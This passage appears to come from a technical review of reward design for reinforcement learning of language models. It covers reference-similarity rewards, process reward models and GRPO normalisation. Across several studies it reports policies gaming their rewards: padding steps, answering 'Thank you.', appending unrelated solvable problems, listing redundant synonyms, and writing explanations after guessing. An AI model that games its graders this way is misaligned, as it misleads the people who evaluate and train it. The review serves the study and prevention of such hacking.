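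The 8-billion-parameter judge's verdict accuracy was within 0.6 points of the verdict-only judge's on all three benchmarks, so more accurate verdicts are a less likely explanation for the better policy than in the other studies. The policy did better on competition mathematics and coding but worse on following precise instructions, where its score fell from 30.3 to 26.9. With one policy per judge and an average gain of 2.1 points, chance could explain some of the difference.

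Arena-Hard is also less independent than it looks, because language models choose the winners and may share some of the judge's preferences. Wang, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using their judges to choose among several answers to coding and mathematics problems with known solutions. On HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks scored by running tests, the untrained policy solved 77.1%. The verdict-only judge's picks from eight answers solved 75.0%, slightly worse than picking at random, while the RM-NLHF judge's picks solved 86.0%. On the mathematics problems, the RM-NLHF judge's lead was only 1.6 points.

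They also tested whether the critiques were useful. Both judges critiqued the same pairs of answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used each critique to write a revised answer, under instructions to change only what the critique called for. Revisions based on the RM-NLHF judge's critiques solved 87.2% of the HumanEval+ tasks, compared with 82.3% for the verdict-only judge, a difference of eight tasks. On mathematics, the RM-NLHF judge's critiques led to a score of 68.4%, compared with 67.0% for the verdict-only judge's. The differences are modest, and an editor as strong as Gemini may fix errors that neither critique mentions. But both judges started from the same answers and the final score came from checking the solutions, so this is the most direct evidence in the four studies that a reward for matching human reasons can make a judge's reasons more useful.

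## Medical and visual questions: rewarding similarity to a reference explanation

Checking a judge's critique against human reasons requires running a capable language model on every rollout. Developers who train models on medical or visual questions often use a simpler reward, the sum of an exact-match check on the answer and a score for how closely the explanation resembles a single reference. That score is based on embeddings, shared words or a list of facts. Studies of such rewards often report higher accuracy, but they rarely test whether the explanations improved.

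### Comparing explanations step by step

In *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, Gulluk and Gevaert (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about X-rays, scans and tissue slides. An encoder turns each step of the model's reasoning, and then the final answer, into a vector. The soft score measures how similar this sequence of vectors is to the sequence for a reference explanation.

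Two explanations seldom have the same number of steps, so the method first aligns them by dynamic time warping, a technique also used to match recordings of the same music played at different speeds. The alignment pairs the first step of one explanation with the first step of the other, and the last with the last. In between, it can move forward in either explanation or in both, but never backward. The method chooses the alignment with the smallest sum of Euclidean distances between paired vectors.

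Suppose the question is whether the heart on an X-ray is a normal size. In the table below, the columns are the three reference steps, the rows are the model's three steps, and the distances are invented.

| Model's step | "This is a chest X-ray" | "The heart fills over half the chest's width" | "The heart is not normal size" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The image is an X-ray" | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| "It shows the chest" | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
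| "The heart is too wide, so its size is not normal" | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Pairing the steps one to one costs 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.8. The cheapest alignment pairs the model's first two steps with the first reference step, and its third step with the other two. This costs 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.5. If $D$ is the lowest cost and $m$ the number of reference steps, the soft score is

$$s = e^{-D/m},$$

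which is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, in this example.

Padding lowers this score, because each extra step must pair with something and adds its distance to $D$ while $m$ stays the same. But a false step may lower it very little, since negating a sentence changes its embedding only slightly. If a reversed claim about the heart's width added 0.1 to one distance, the score would fall from 0.61 to 0.59.

The full reward is the sum of this soft score, one point for an exact match, and one point for the right format, with no gate. The soft score is above 0 and at most 1, so a wrong answer can't score higher than a right one if both have the right format, but it can still score above the group's average.

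| Training | Mean accuracy on six datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 59.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning on format | 59.4 |
| Format and exact match | 65.9 |
| Format, exact match and one-to-one alignment | 67.2 |
| Format, exact match and time warping | 68.9 |
| Format, exact match and both alignments | 67.6 |

Adding time warping to the exact-match reward raised accuracy by 3.0 points, with gains on all six datasets. One-to-one alignment, which penalises gaps, did less well, but about half of the difference comes from a single dataset.

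Some of the gain may come from partial credit for the final answer rather than from better reasoning. The final answer is part of the aligned sequence, so the soft score gives some credit for near misses, while exact match requires the same wording. For one scan, the dataset's answer is "calcified atherosclerosis" and the reference explanation ends with "calcifications or atherosclerotic plaques", which exact match would treat as different answers. A run that left the final answer out of the alignment would show how much the reasoning steps contribute.

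Gulluk and Gevaert score only the final answers and report no test for gaming, so their results can't show whether the explanations became more accurate or just more like the references.

The reference explanations can also contain errors. Two vision-language models proposed the reasoning steps, and DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, judged them. The search continued until it reached the correct answer, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. One reference explains a "right upper lobe herniation" by describing displacement in the lower part of the right lung, and then rules out the other options. A similarity score rewards the model for repeating that mistaken description.

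Zhang, Ye and Zheng (2025), in *Towards Omnidirectional Reasoning with 360-R1*, used DeepSeek-V3, a language model, to grade responses to questions about panoramic indoor photographs. It scored both the reasoning and the answer for similarity to references. Each of these scores had a weight of 0.45, and format had a weight of 0.1. Because the answer is also graded by similarity, this reward has no exact check on correctness.

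After training, the combined score for reasoning and answers rose from 50.6 to 54.7 with a DeepSeek model as evaluator, and from 43.1 to 50.0 with a Qwen model. The second result is more reassuring because the Qwen evaluator did not supply the reward. But it also measures agreement with references that models helped write, and the paper reports no test for gaming. In short runs, moving 0.05 of the weight from reasoning to answers lowered the Qwen score by 3.2 points, and moving the same amount from answers to reasoning lowered the score by 2.1. The score is unlikely to be that sensitive to the weighting, so noise probably explains much of these drops.

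### Shared words and facts from a graph

In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) compared three soft scores on multiple-choice medical questions. They generated the questions from a knowledge graph, a database of facts that each link two entities, such as a drug and a disease. Each question is based on a path of linked facts, which also indicates what a good explanation should mention.

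Their first soft score is the Jaccard similarity between the words of the model's reasoning and those of a reference written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, reduced if the model repeats itself. Adding a single word can change the diagnosis but hardly affect this score. Suppose the reference includes "The patient has chest pain at rest, the ECG shows no ST elevation and troponin is raised." Damaged heart muscle releases troponin, so these findings point to a heart attack. If the model writes "troponin is not raised", the findings point to unstable angina instead. The two sentences share 16 of 17 distinct words, for a Jaccard score of 0.94. In a longer explanation that already contains "not" elsewhere, the added word would not change the score.

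The second score, for thinking quality, gives 50% for writing more than 20 characters, 30% for using words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% for numbered lists. Since none of this depends on medical content, a model can earn full marks with a numbered list of false statements that includes those words.

The third score rewards coverage of the path. If $T(r)$ is the set of words in the reasoning and $T(P)$ the set of words for the entities on the path, then

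$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T(r)\cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|}.$$

The path reward is 1.2 times coverage, plus 0.3 if at least two path words appear, for a maximum of 1.5. It again penalizes repetition. This avoids rewarding the reference's connecting phrases and style, but it is still a word count. It ignores how the reasoning relates the entities, so "troponin is not raised" would score the same as "troponin is raised". Extra words also don't reduce coverage, whereas they lower a Jaccard score.

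Kansal and Jha first trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy before training was 65.0%.

| Training questions | Correctness check only (%) | Check and Jaccard (%) | Check and path (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.4 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| 10,000 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 64.2 |
| 24,660 | 70.2 | 65.8 | 68.4 |

Adding Jaccard similarity lowered accuracy in every case, by up to 4.4 points. Kansal and Jha conclude that the Jaccard reward teaches the model to imitate the reference's style. However, the path reward also lowered accuracy in every case, and did worse than Jaccard in two of the three cases.

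The path reward looked much better when reinforcement learning came after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 19,660 examples raised accuracy to 70.9%, and reinforcement learning then used 5,000 examples. In this table, the "negative check" gives 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, instead of 1 and 0.

| Reward after fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Check only | 79.5 |
| Negative check only | 79.5 |
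| Path only | 79.3 |
| Check and path | 68.0 |
| Check, path, Jaccard and thinking quality | 55.2 |
| Negative check and path | 82.2 |

The reward with all four terms did far worse than fine-tuning alone. Kansal and Jha suggest that conflicting signals or reward hacking caused the collapse, and they describe thinking quality as unstable and prone to hacking. But they didn't test Jaccard or thinking quality separately after fine-tuning, and the reward with only the check and path terms had already lost 11 points. So we can't tell from the collapse how much harm Jaccard and thinking quality each did.

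If the runs followed the printed formulas, the negative check is unlikely to explain the jump from 68.0% to 82.2%. The runs sampled only two answers per question, and with two answers GRPO gives the higher-scoring one the same advantage however small its lead. The check widens the gap between right and wrong from 1.0 to 1.1, so it changes which answer scores higher only when a wrong answer leads on the path reward by between 1.0 and 1.1. Instability between runs may account for much of the jump.

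The best reward also fails the test for reversals, because it gives −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 to a wrong answer that names every entity on the path and only 0.1 to a right answer that names none.

The same recipe raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 76.0% after fine-tuning alone to 83.6%. The gain was 11.1 points on questions that required linking five facts, although the training questions never required more than three. This is an impressive result for the whole procedure, but the researchers did not train the larger model with only a correctness check, and in the smaller model that check alone produced most of the gain. Shuffling the wrong options barely hurt accuracy, but Kansal and Jha did not test whether the model had learned to list likely path entities.

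### When synonyms cost nothing

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, found a clear case of gaming in a task where the answer is a list of words. Their model watches a video and names the person's emotions without a fixed list of options. The scoring rule therefore treats different forms of a word as the same, merges synonyms, and groups related emotions using five published "emotion wheels". It then calculates F1 between the model's groups and the annotators' groups for each wheel and averages the results.

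Suppose the annotators chose "happy" and "proud". The answer "happy" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. If the model adds "joyful", "cheerful" and "glad", the rule merges them all into "happy" and F1 stays at 0.67. If it also adds "satisfied", a wheel might group it with "happy", which leaves F1 unchanged, or with "proud", which raises it. The model learned to write long lists of redundant emotion words.

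Lian and colleagues tried three penalties, each a factor that multiplies the reward when the number of words the model lists, $n$, exceeds the number in the annotators' reference, $m$.

| Penalty | Multiplier for $n = 8$, $m = 4$ | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| $1/(n-m+1)$ | 0.20 | 67.74 |
| $m/n$ | 0.50 | 68.05 |
| $\log m/\log n$ | 0.67 | 68.00 |
| None | 1.00 | 68.39 |

(The first three scores are averages of three runs, and the last is from one run.) All three penalties stopped the long lists and barely lowered the test score, which also doesn't penalize added synonyms. The strictest penalty made the reward deteriorate, so the paper recommends the other two. However, the logarithmic penalty, otherwise the most lenient, becomes the harshest when the reference has only one word, because $\log m$ is then zero and any longer list earns nothing.

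A length penalty can also reward answers that are too short. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* uses $m/n$ for a similar task, with no upper limit in the printed formula. Listing two emotions when the reference has six would triple the accuracy term, unless the paper's normalisation of each term to between 0 and 1 removes the bonus. The trained model usually lists two emotions, while the references typically have five to eight. The paper takes this as evidence that the penalty prevents "label dumping", but the penalty may also have taught the model to leave emotions out.

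The same reward compares the visual and audio cues in the model's explanation with annotated cues. A cue scores 1 if its cosine similarity to the closest annotated cue is at least 0.7, 0.5 if the similarity is between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise. Removing this term lowered the average test score from 43.0 to 39.3, so the term seems to help. But it averages over only the cues the model mentions, so an explanation with one safe cue can get the full score even if it omits all the others.

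### Answering first and explaining afterwards

A medical model can also avoid reasoning altogether. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) adds two penalties to the correctness reward for medical question answering, one for giving the final answer without reasoning first and one for using non-standard formats that exploit the reward. In tests on two 3-billion-parameter models, the combined reward reduced these violations while accuracy remained good. Human raters and a language model grader also favoured the results, though the sample was small.

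These penalties discourage explanations written after the answer, but they control only the form of the output. A model can satisfy them by writing a plausible paragraph first and then giving the answer it would have given anyway.

### The limits of a single reference

A question can have several good explanations, but a score based on similarity to one reference gives the others less credit. One of Kansal and Jha's questions is about a 17-year-old with a bone cancer who needs help with nutrition. The correct option concerns the danger that anabolic steroids pose to a pregnancy. The reference path also includes brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide, which a doctor would have no reason to mention. The trained model's sample answer mentions neither, so it would lose path reward.

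GRPO can turn such a deduction into a strong penalty. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, but three have a similarity score of 0.8 and one scores 0.4 because it uses a different but valid argument. The unusual answer gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a wrong answer would get if the other three were right and correctness were the only reward. A correctness gate doesn't help, because all four answers pass it. Scoring each answer against several references and taking the best match would reduce the problem, but requires writing more references.

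As with a judge's critique, a close match with a good reference doesn't show that the stated reasoning produced the answer. A model might recognise an enlarged heart at once and then write the measurements that reference explanations usually include. The sample answer about the 17-year-old picks the right option even though it claims that she is "not yet of childbearing age", an error that undermines the argument about pregnancy.

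Lian and colleagues found that their model did better without written reasoning. Rewarding its reasoning for agreeing with the labels worked about as well as rewarding the answer, but using all five rewards together gave worse results than using only the accuracy and format rewards. Results improved further when they trained the model to give only the emotion words. They think this is because the example explanations were noisy and writing explanations made the task harder for the model.

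*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models guess and then check their guesses on science questions because, when only the final answer earns a reward, guessing always beats giving up. The paper suggests penalising the process as well as the outcome. Similarity to a reference is a weak basis for that penalty, since a model that has guessed the answer can still write the expected derivation. A more direct test would be to alter a step in the model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes, but neither Gulluk and Gevaert nor Kansal and Jha report such a test.

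## Mathematics: adding scores for each reasoning step

In mathematics, a soft score doesn't need a reference explanation, because a grader can check whether each step of a solution is valid. A process reward model does this by reading the question and the solution so far, then scoring the latest step. Adding these scores to a final-answer check gives the policy feedback on where a solution went wrong, but it also lets the policy raise its reward by changing how many steps it writes.

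### Training a process reward model

The training data consists of solutions with a label on every step. PRM800K, the most widely used dataset, has 800,000 human labels for only 12,000 problems, as Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues note in *ScalePRM* (2025). A cheaper method has a model finish each partial solution several times and labels the latest step by how often the completions reach the known answer. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, human annotators mark whether a step is valid, while the sampled completions estimate the chance of success from that point. A valid step towards a dead end would therefore get a good label from a human but a low score from the completions.

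Most process reward models are language models whose last layer outputs a single number. If $y_i$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and $q_i$ is the predicted probability that step $i$ is good, training minimises

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i\log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\big].$$

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PRM800K this way. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, it scored 57.5 out of 100, slightly above the best earlier model of its kind. The model Rahman and colleagues built later that year scored 67.5. Both models still make many mistakes, which a policy can learn to exploit.

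The simplest way to combine step scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ with a correctness check $c$ is to add everything up. Training can then give each step its own credit, by counting only the rewards that come from that step onwards:

$$G_t = c + \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i.$$

### Why a sum rewards extra steps

Suppose a four-step solution has an error in its third step and gets step scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.8 and 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows what the policy gains in reward from changing the solution in different ways, not counting the correctness check.

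| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Original four steps | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Two easy steps added, each scoring 0.9 | 3.4 | −0.8 |
| Error repaired, so that step three scores 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Solution stops after step two | 1.7 | 0.8 |

If the step scores are summed, adding two filler steps raises the reward more than repairing the error does, and the policy can keep adding them. Even giving up before the difficult step gets a slightly higher reward than attempting it and failing. Using the minimum step score instead removes the benefit of filler, because adding steps can't raise the minimum.

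Cheng and colleagues show the effect in a real rollout with three planning steps followed by six steps that attempt a solution. With summed scores and no baseline, the planning steps get advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and all six solution steps get negative advantages. Training therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely. In one of their examples, the trained policy answers a trigonometry question with seven steps, each under its own heading, about which identities to use. The last step is an instruction to add up the results, but the response never calculates any.

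Training with summed scores collapsed after 25 steps, whether or not the reward included an answer check on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Developers who use process reward models to choose among finished solutions often rank each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues apply the same rule in training and call the method PURE. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the minimum score as its return, and later steps get 0. In the four-step example, the returns are −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and 0.

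They implement this by reweighting the scores, so that the rest of the training code can still add them up:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, nearly all the weight in the example falls on the bad step. With a milder $T = 1$, the formula makes every advantage in the nine-step rollout negative and penalizes the first incorrect step most.

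The table gives average percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives results from training in which only 800 of about 8,000 problems had an answer to check against.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer check only | Step scores only | Step scores and 10% checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
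| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores only, the paper prints an average of 49.3, but the five results average 48.3.)

Step scores alone did about as well as checking every answer, and the policies that used them needed only about 30% of the training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Combining the two did best for all three models. The five-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less reliable than it looks because it comes almost entirely from AMC23, a small competition test on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain over the answer check was 0.6 points. Cheng and colleagues also report results from each run's best checkpoint, which hides any later collapse.

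### Responses with one step or none

Training on step scores alone did lead to such a collapse. Around training step 270, the step scores kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. As the last row of the four-step table shows, stopping early gives the highest minimum score, because a solution without difficult steps has no low-scoring ones.

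Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step using only the text before it and therefore can't account for the response ending there. "Thank you" contains no mathematical error, so it scores well. They consider this exploit inevitable when step scores are the only reward, and add an answer check, which a response with no answer always fails. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable.

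Another exploit came from the baseline that training subtracts from the rewards. One version subtracted the other responses' average score per step, once for every step. Suppose every response has a total of 0.6 after reweighting and the others have six steps each, so their average per step is 0.1. A six-step response then gets 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, a twelve-step response gets −0.6, and a one-step response gets +0.5. The policy learned to leave out the blank lines that separate steps, so the scoring model had to treat the whole response as one step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the same amount at every token, however many steps the response has.

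The answer check has limits too. Another run kept the checked answers but doubled the step scores. Training went well for 360 steps, until some very long and repetitive responses ended in the right answer. The check passed them, and the process reward model, whose training data contained no such text, didn't mark them down. Accuracy collapsed within five updates. Giving these responses no credit for the right answer hardly helped, because the policy began to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the repetition detector missed.

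### Appending, splitting and merging steps

Rahman and colleagues trained a process reward model that writes out its reasoning about each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict on the answer. To make the training labels, another language model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority vote on each step became its label. They then used the reward model to train a policy without an answer key, so the 0-or-1 term in their rewards, $v$, is the reward model's verdict rather than a correctness check.

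Their simplest reward was $R = v$. The policy learned to attempt the question, fail, and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. For example, when asked how many minutes a walk takes (the answer is 204), the policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received the full reward. Within 50 to 100 training steps, the average reward was at its maximum and benchmark accuracy was near zero. The formula allowed this because $v$ is a judgment of the whole text and does not specify which problem it concerns. An exact comparison with 204 would have given 0.

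The fix was a format check $f$, which is 1 only if the response has one answer section, one boxed result and no text after the answer. The reward becomes $R = f v$.

The next reward added the share of steps marked correct, $k$ out of $n$:

$$R = f\left(0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,v\right).$$

If $m$ steps are marked wrong, the fraction of correct steps, $k/n$, is $1 - m/n$, so the policy can raise it by splitting correct steps into smaller ones. A failed solution with one wrong step in four earns 0.30, and the same solution with one wrong step in twenty earns 0.38. When every rollout in a GRPO group fails, that difference determines which one training reinforces. On a problem about number bases, the policy used 19 steps early in training and 39 later, when it gave separate steps to remarks such as "$17_b$ is a number in base $b$". Both answers were right, but the policy trained with this reward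 was the least accurate overall of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

A third reward used the advantage from $fv$ to credit only the steps marked correct in a successful solution and penalize only the steps marked incorrect in a failed one. This also led to ever longer solutions. The process reward model judged long texts poorly and marked few of their steps incorrect, so most steps in a long failed solution received no penalty.

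The fourth reward had the opposite effect, and the policy collapsed its solutions into single steps. The process reward model usually passed these after evaluating only the opening part. Each step earns $+1/n$ if it is correct and $-1/n$ if not, and training subtracts the average over all steps in the group. Suppose 15 rollouts have ten correct steps each, and a sixteenth puts its whole solution into a single step that also passes. The average over the 151 steps is 0.106. Before scaling, the first step of a ten-step solution gets $10 \times (0.1 - 0.106) = -0.06$, while the single step gets $1 - 0.106 = 0.89$. The rejected PURE baseline has the same fault, since it also subtracts an average once per step.

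Rahman and colleagues mention penalizing the number of steps as the remedy for both this reward and the selective one, but give no formula. The selective reward then did best, averaging 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.2% for the $1/n$ reward and 41.1% for plain $fv$. Two of the three benchmarks are competition exams with few problems, so the lead could be due to chance.

The evidence is better for using step judgements to improve the verdict itself. With the same $fv$ reward, training with a grader that reasoned about each step before its verdict gave 41.1%, compared with 34.0% for one that marked steps without giving reasons and 33.5% for one that gave only a verdict. The policy trained with the reasoning grader also beat one trained with an exact answer check, by 47.4% to 43.9% on six benchmarks. This may be because the grader also rejects right answers with faulty reasoning,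 which the exact check would reward.

### Tying each step to the final answer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, keep the sum but change what the scores mean. Their model predicts $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ takes the solution past recovery, given that all earlier steps were sound. The estimated probability that a solution is still on course after step $t$ is

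$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-h_k),$$

and the reward for each step is $r_t = \log(1-h_t)$. The rewards for a whole solution add up to $\log S_n$, so their sum measures how likely the final answer is to be right.

These rewards are never positive, so filler can't raise the total. If the four steps have $h$ values of 0.05, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.05, the total is −1.76. Adding two steps with $h = 0.02$ lowers it to −1.80, while repairing the third step to 0.05 instead raises it to −0.21. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on solutions labelled with their first wrong step. Training raises $S_n$ for correct solutions, lowers it for wrong ones, and encourages the model to predict the first error at the labelled step.

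They trained several policies from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The averages below come from their published results on six benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step scores | 36.9 |
| Step scores trained to rank steps within a solution | 36.6 |
| PURE's minimum rule | 42.2 |
| Conditional step scores | 48.5 |
| Answer check only | 43.7 |
| PURE's minimum rule and answer check | 46.7 |
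| Conditional step scores and answer check | 49.7 |

Conditional scores did best both with and without the answer check. Adding the check lowered accuracy on one 30-question competition from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three questions, but raised the average on the other five benchmarks by 3.3 points.

The repeat score measures repetition as 1 minus the share of pairs or triples of consecutive words that are distinct, whichever gives the higher value. For example, a sentence of six different words written ten times contains 59 pairs, of which only six are distinct, so it scores 0.90. With the two ordinary kinds of step score, the repeat score rose almost to its maximum and the reward also rose, while accuracy fell. One response to a question about arithmetic sequences ended up repeating the line "Let's solve the first 9 terms" and then just "Let9". With conditional scores, the policy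 did not become repetitive in this way, and its accuracy kept improving.

The logarithm alone doesn't explain the result. When Zhang and colleagues took the logarithm of ordinary step scores, the responses became very short, which makes sense if every step lowers the total reward. They also tried $1-h_t$ without the logarithm. This is positive for every step, so it should encourage longer responses, but the responses shrank as well. Calculating the reward per step therefore works well for finding loopholes but is less reliable for predicting which one a policy will use.

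### Bonuses that cancel out

Zhang and colleagues derive their reward from potential-based shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It adds guidance along the way without changing which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state, here the question plus the steps so far. The bonus for a step is the change in that number:

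$$F_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Without discounting, later rewards count as much as earlier ones. When the bonuses are added up, every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$ remains. If the designer sets $\Phi$ to 0 for every finished response, the total is $-\Phi(\text{start})$. Suppose $\Phi$ is an estimated chance of success that goes from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and then to 0 at the end. The bonuses are +0.2, −0.5, +0.4 and −0.6, which add up to −0.5. A twenty-step response to the same question also gets −0.5, so only the answer check can make one response score higher than another.

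The theorem requires the potential to be reset to a fixed value when the solution finishes, and Zhang and colleagues don't do this. Their potential, $\log S_t$, keeps its value at the end, so the total bonus is $\log S_n$ and differs between responses. Without an answer check, this bonus is the whole reward, and there is no original reward to preserve. With a check worth one point, a right answer that the model gives a 20% chance earns $1 + \log 0.2 = -0.61$, while a wrong answer that it gives a 90% chance earns $\log 0.9 = -0.11$. A wrong answer earns more than a right one whenever its estimated chance is more than about 2.7 times as high. The method's good results are evidence for its step scores, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

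Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, do make the bonuses cancel. Their simpler method subtracts the solution's mean step score $\bar F$ from every step score:

$$F'_t = F_t - \bar F.$$

The scores 0.9, 0.8, −0.8 and 0.7 have a mean of 0.4. Subtracting it from each score gives 0.5, 0.4, −1.2 and 0.3, which add up to zero. Filler steps therefore change the individual bonuses but never the total. A second method adjusts the totals only as much as needed to keep every wrong solution below the best correct one.

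Forbes and colleagues tested both corrections on about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 questions from several subjects, with each step labelled +1 or −1. Under the plain sum of answer check and step labels, about 30% of the solutions with the top score for their question were wrong. With either correction, none of the top-scoring solutions were wrong. The mean-subtraction method necessarily gives this result, because its total reward is the answer check alone. They trained no policy, so the test doesn't show how well the corrected scores work in practice.

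### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem describes the best possible policy, and training stops well short of it. When every answer in a group is wrong, the updates depend only on the step bonuses. In the example, the last step follows an error and leads to a wrong answer, but its return is still +0.3, so training would make it more likely before any baseline is subtracted. A process reward model with systematic mistakes can therefore push the policy in a bad direction for a long time, even if unlimited training would eventually correct it. Clipping, KL penalties and baselines that depend on the number of steps also change what training optimises, so the proof may not hold for a real run. Fading out the step scores before training ends would reduce some of their influence.

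Standard GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if the step bonuses add up to the same total for every rollout, subtracting the group mean removes them entirely. Such bonuses can help only when training gives different steps different credit.

The guarantee works by removing step scores from the total, so a right answer reached through false steps earns exactly as much as one with a sound derivation. Even perfect optimisation would therefore not favour good reasoning. That is fine if the designer added step scores only to speed up learning. If the reasoning matters in itself, its quality has to affect the total, for example by giving correct solutions a higher total when their reasoning is better.

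## How normalisation changes the weights a designer sets

A designer who cares most about correct answers will usually give the similarity score for reasoning a small weight. GRPO can undo this weighting because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. When every rollout in a group has the right answer, only the similarity score varies, and the division scales its differences to a standard deviation of one, however small the weight is.

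Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, the soft score has a weight of 0.01, and all four rollouts for a question are right.

| Soft score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.002 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | 1.004 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 1.006 | +0.45 |
| 0.8 | 1.008 | +1.34 |

The rewards differ by at most 0.006, but training pushes against the first answer harder than it would against a wrong answer in a group of two right and two wrong scored by a plain correctness check, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. A weight of 0.0001 or 10 would produce the same advantages as 0.01.

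If the group also includes a fifth rollout that is wrong and earns 0, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.00 and the four right answers get between +0.49 and +0.51. The gap in advantage between the best and worst explanations among those four shrinks from 2.68 to 0.015, which is roughly what the designer intended.

### Why the weight cancels

In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive the general result. If every rollout in a group is right, the reward is $R_i = w_c + w s_i$, where $w$ is the soft weight, and the advantage is

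$$A_i = \frac{w\,(s_i-\bar s)}{w\,\sigma_s+\epsilon} = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s+\epsilon/w}.$$

Here $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the soft scores in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With their setting of $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the weight in the example would have to fall below five millionths before the constant halved the advantages. The correctness weight $w_c$ disappears because every rollout earns it. If there are several soft scores, only the ratios between their weights matter. (Gwak and Ritter use the sample standard deviation, which would give ±1.16 and ±0.39 in the example.)

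A gate doesn't prevent this, because every rollout in the group passes it. Gwak and Ritter's reward has both a gate and a strict cap. They train without an answer key, so the majority answer stands in for the correct one. A rollout earns +1 for agreeing with the majority and −1 for disagreeing, and only agreeing rollouts can receive a further bonus or deduction of at most 0.05. A disagreeing rollout can never outrank an agreeing one, but when all of them agree, the adjustment still produces full-sized advantages. Multiplying the terms has the same limitation. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that a length score multiplied by the task reward gains influence as task rewards rise, and if every task reward is 1, the product is the length score.

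All-correct groups become common as accuracy rises. With eight answers per group, a policy that gets a question right half the time produces an all-correct group about once in 256. At 90% accuracy the chance is 43%, and at 95% it is 66%. Average accuracy can understate how common these groups are, because questions differ in difficulty. If a policy always gets half the questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the others, its average accuracy is 75% and about half of its groups are all correct, compared with 10% if it had a 75% chance on every question.

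Without a gate, the same thing happens in groups where every answer is wrong. When every attempt at fixing a bug fails, *RLVP* (2026) relies on this by rewarding the policy for running the tests and penalising it for destructive commands. That is reasonable if the extra signal is trustworthy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) warns that updates are noisiest where rewards vary least, because the division enlarges the noise along with the signal.

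*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) applies the argument to a length penalty on two wrong answers and finds that the steepness of the penalty cancels out. The problem is that standardising any two different rewards gives exactly +1 and −1, so the advantage stays at full size even when the difference in length is trivial. The paper also concludes that the advantage grows without limit as the two lengths converge, but that can't be right for only two answers.

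### The effective weight in a mixed group

When correctness does vary, the soft weight has some effect, but still not the one the designer wrote down. If $z_{k,i}$ is rollout $i$'s standardised score on term $k$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\,z_{k,i},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of term $k$ in the group and $\sigma_R$ is that of the total reward. A term's influence is therefore proportional to its weight times its spread. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identified this bias towards high-variance rewards and proposed rescaling each reward by its variance, with tests on translation and instruction following.

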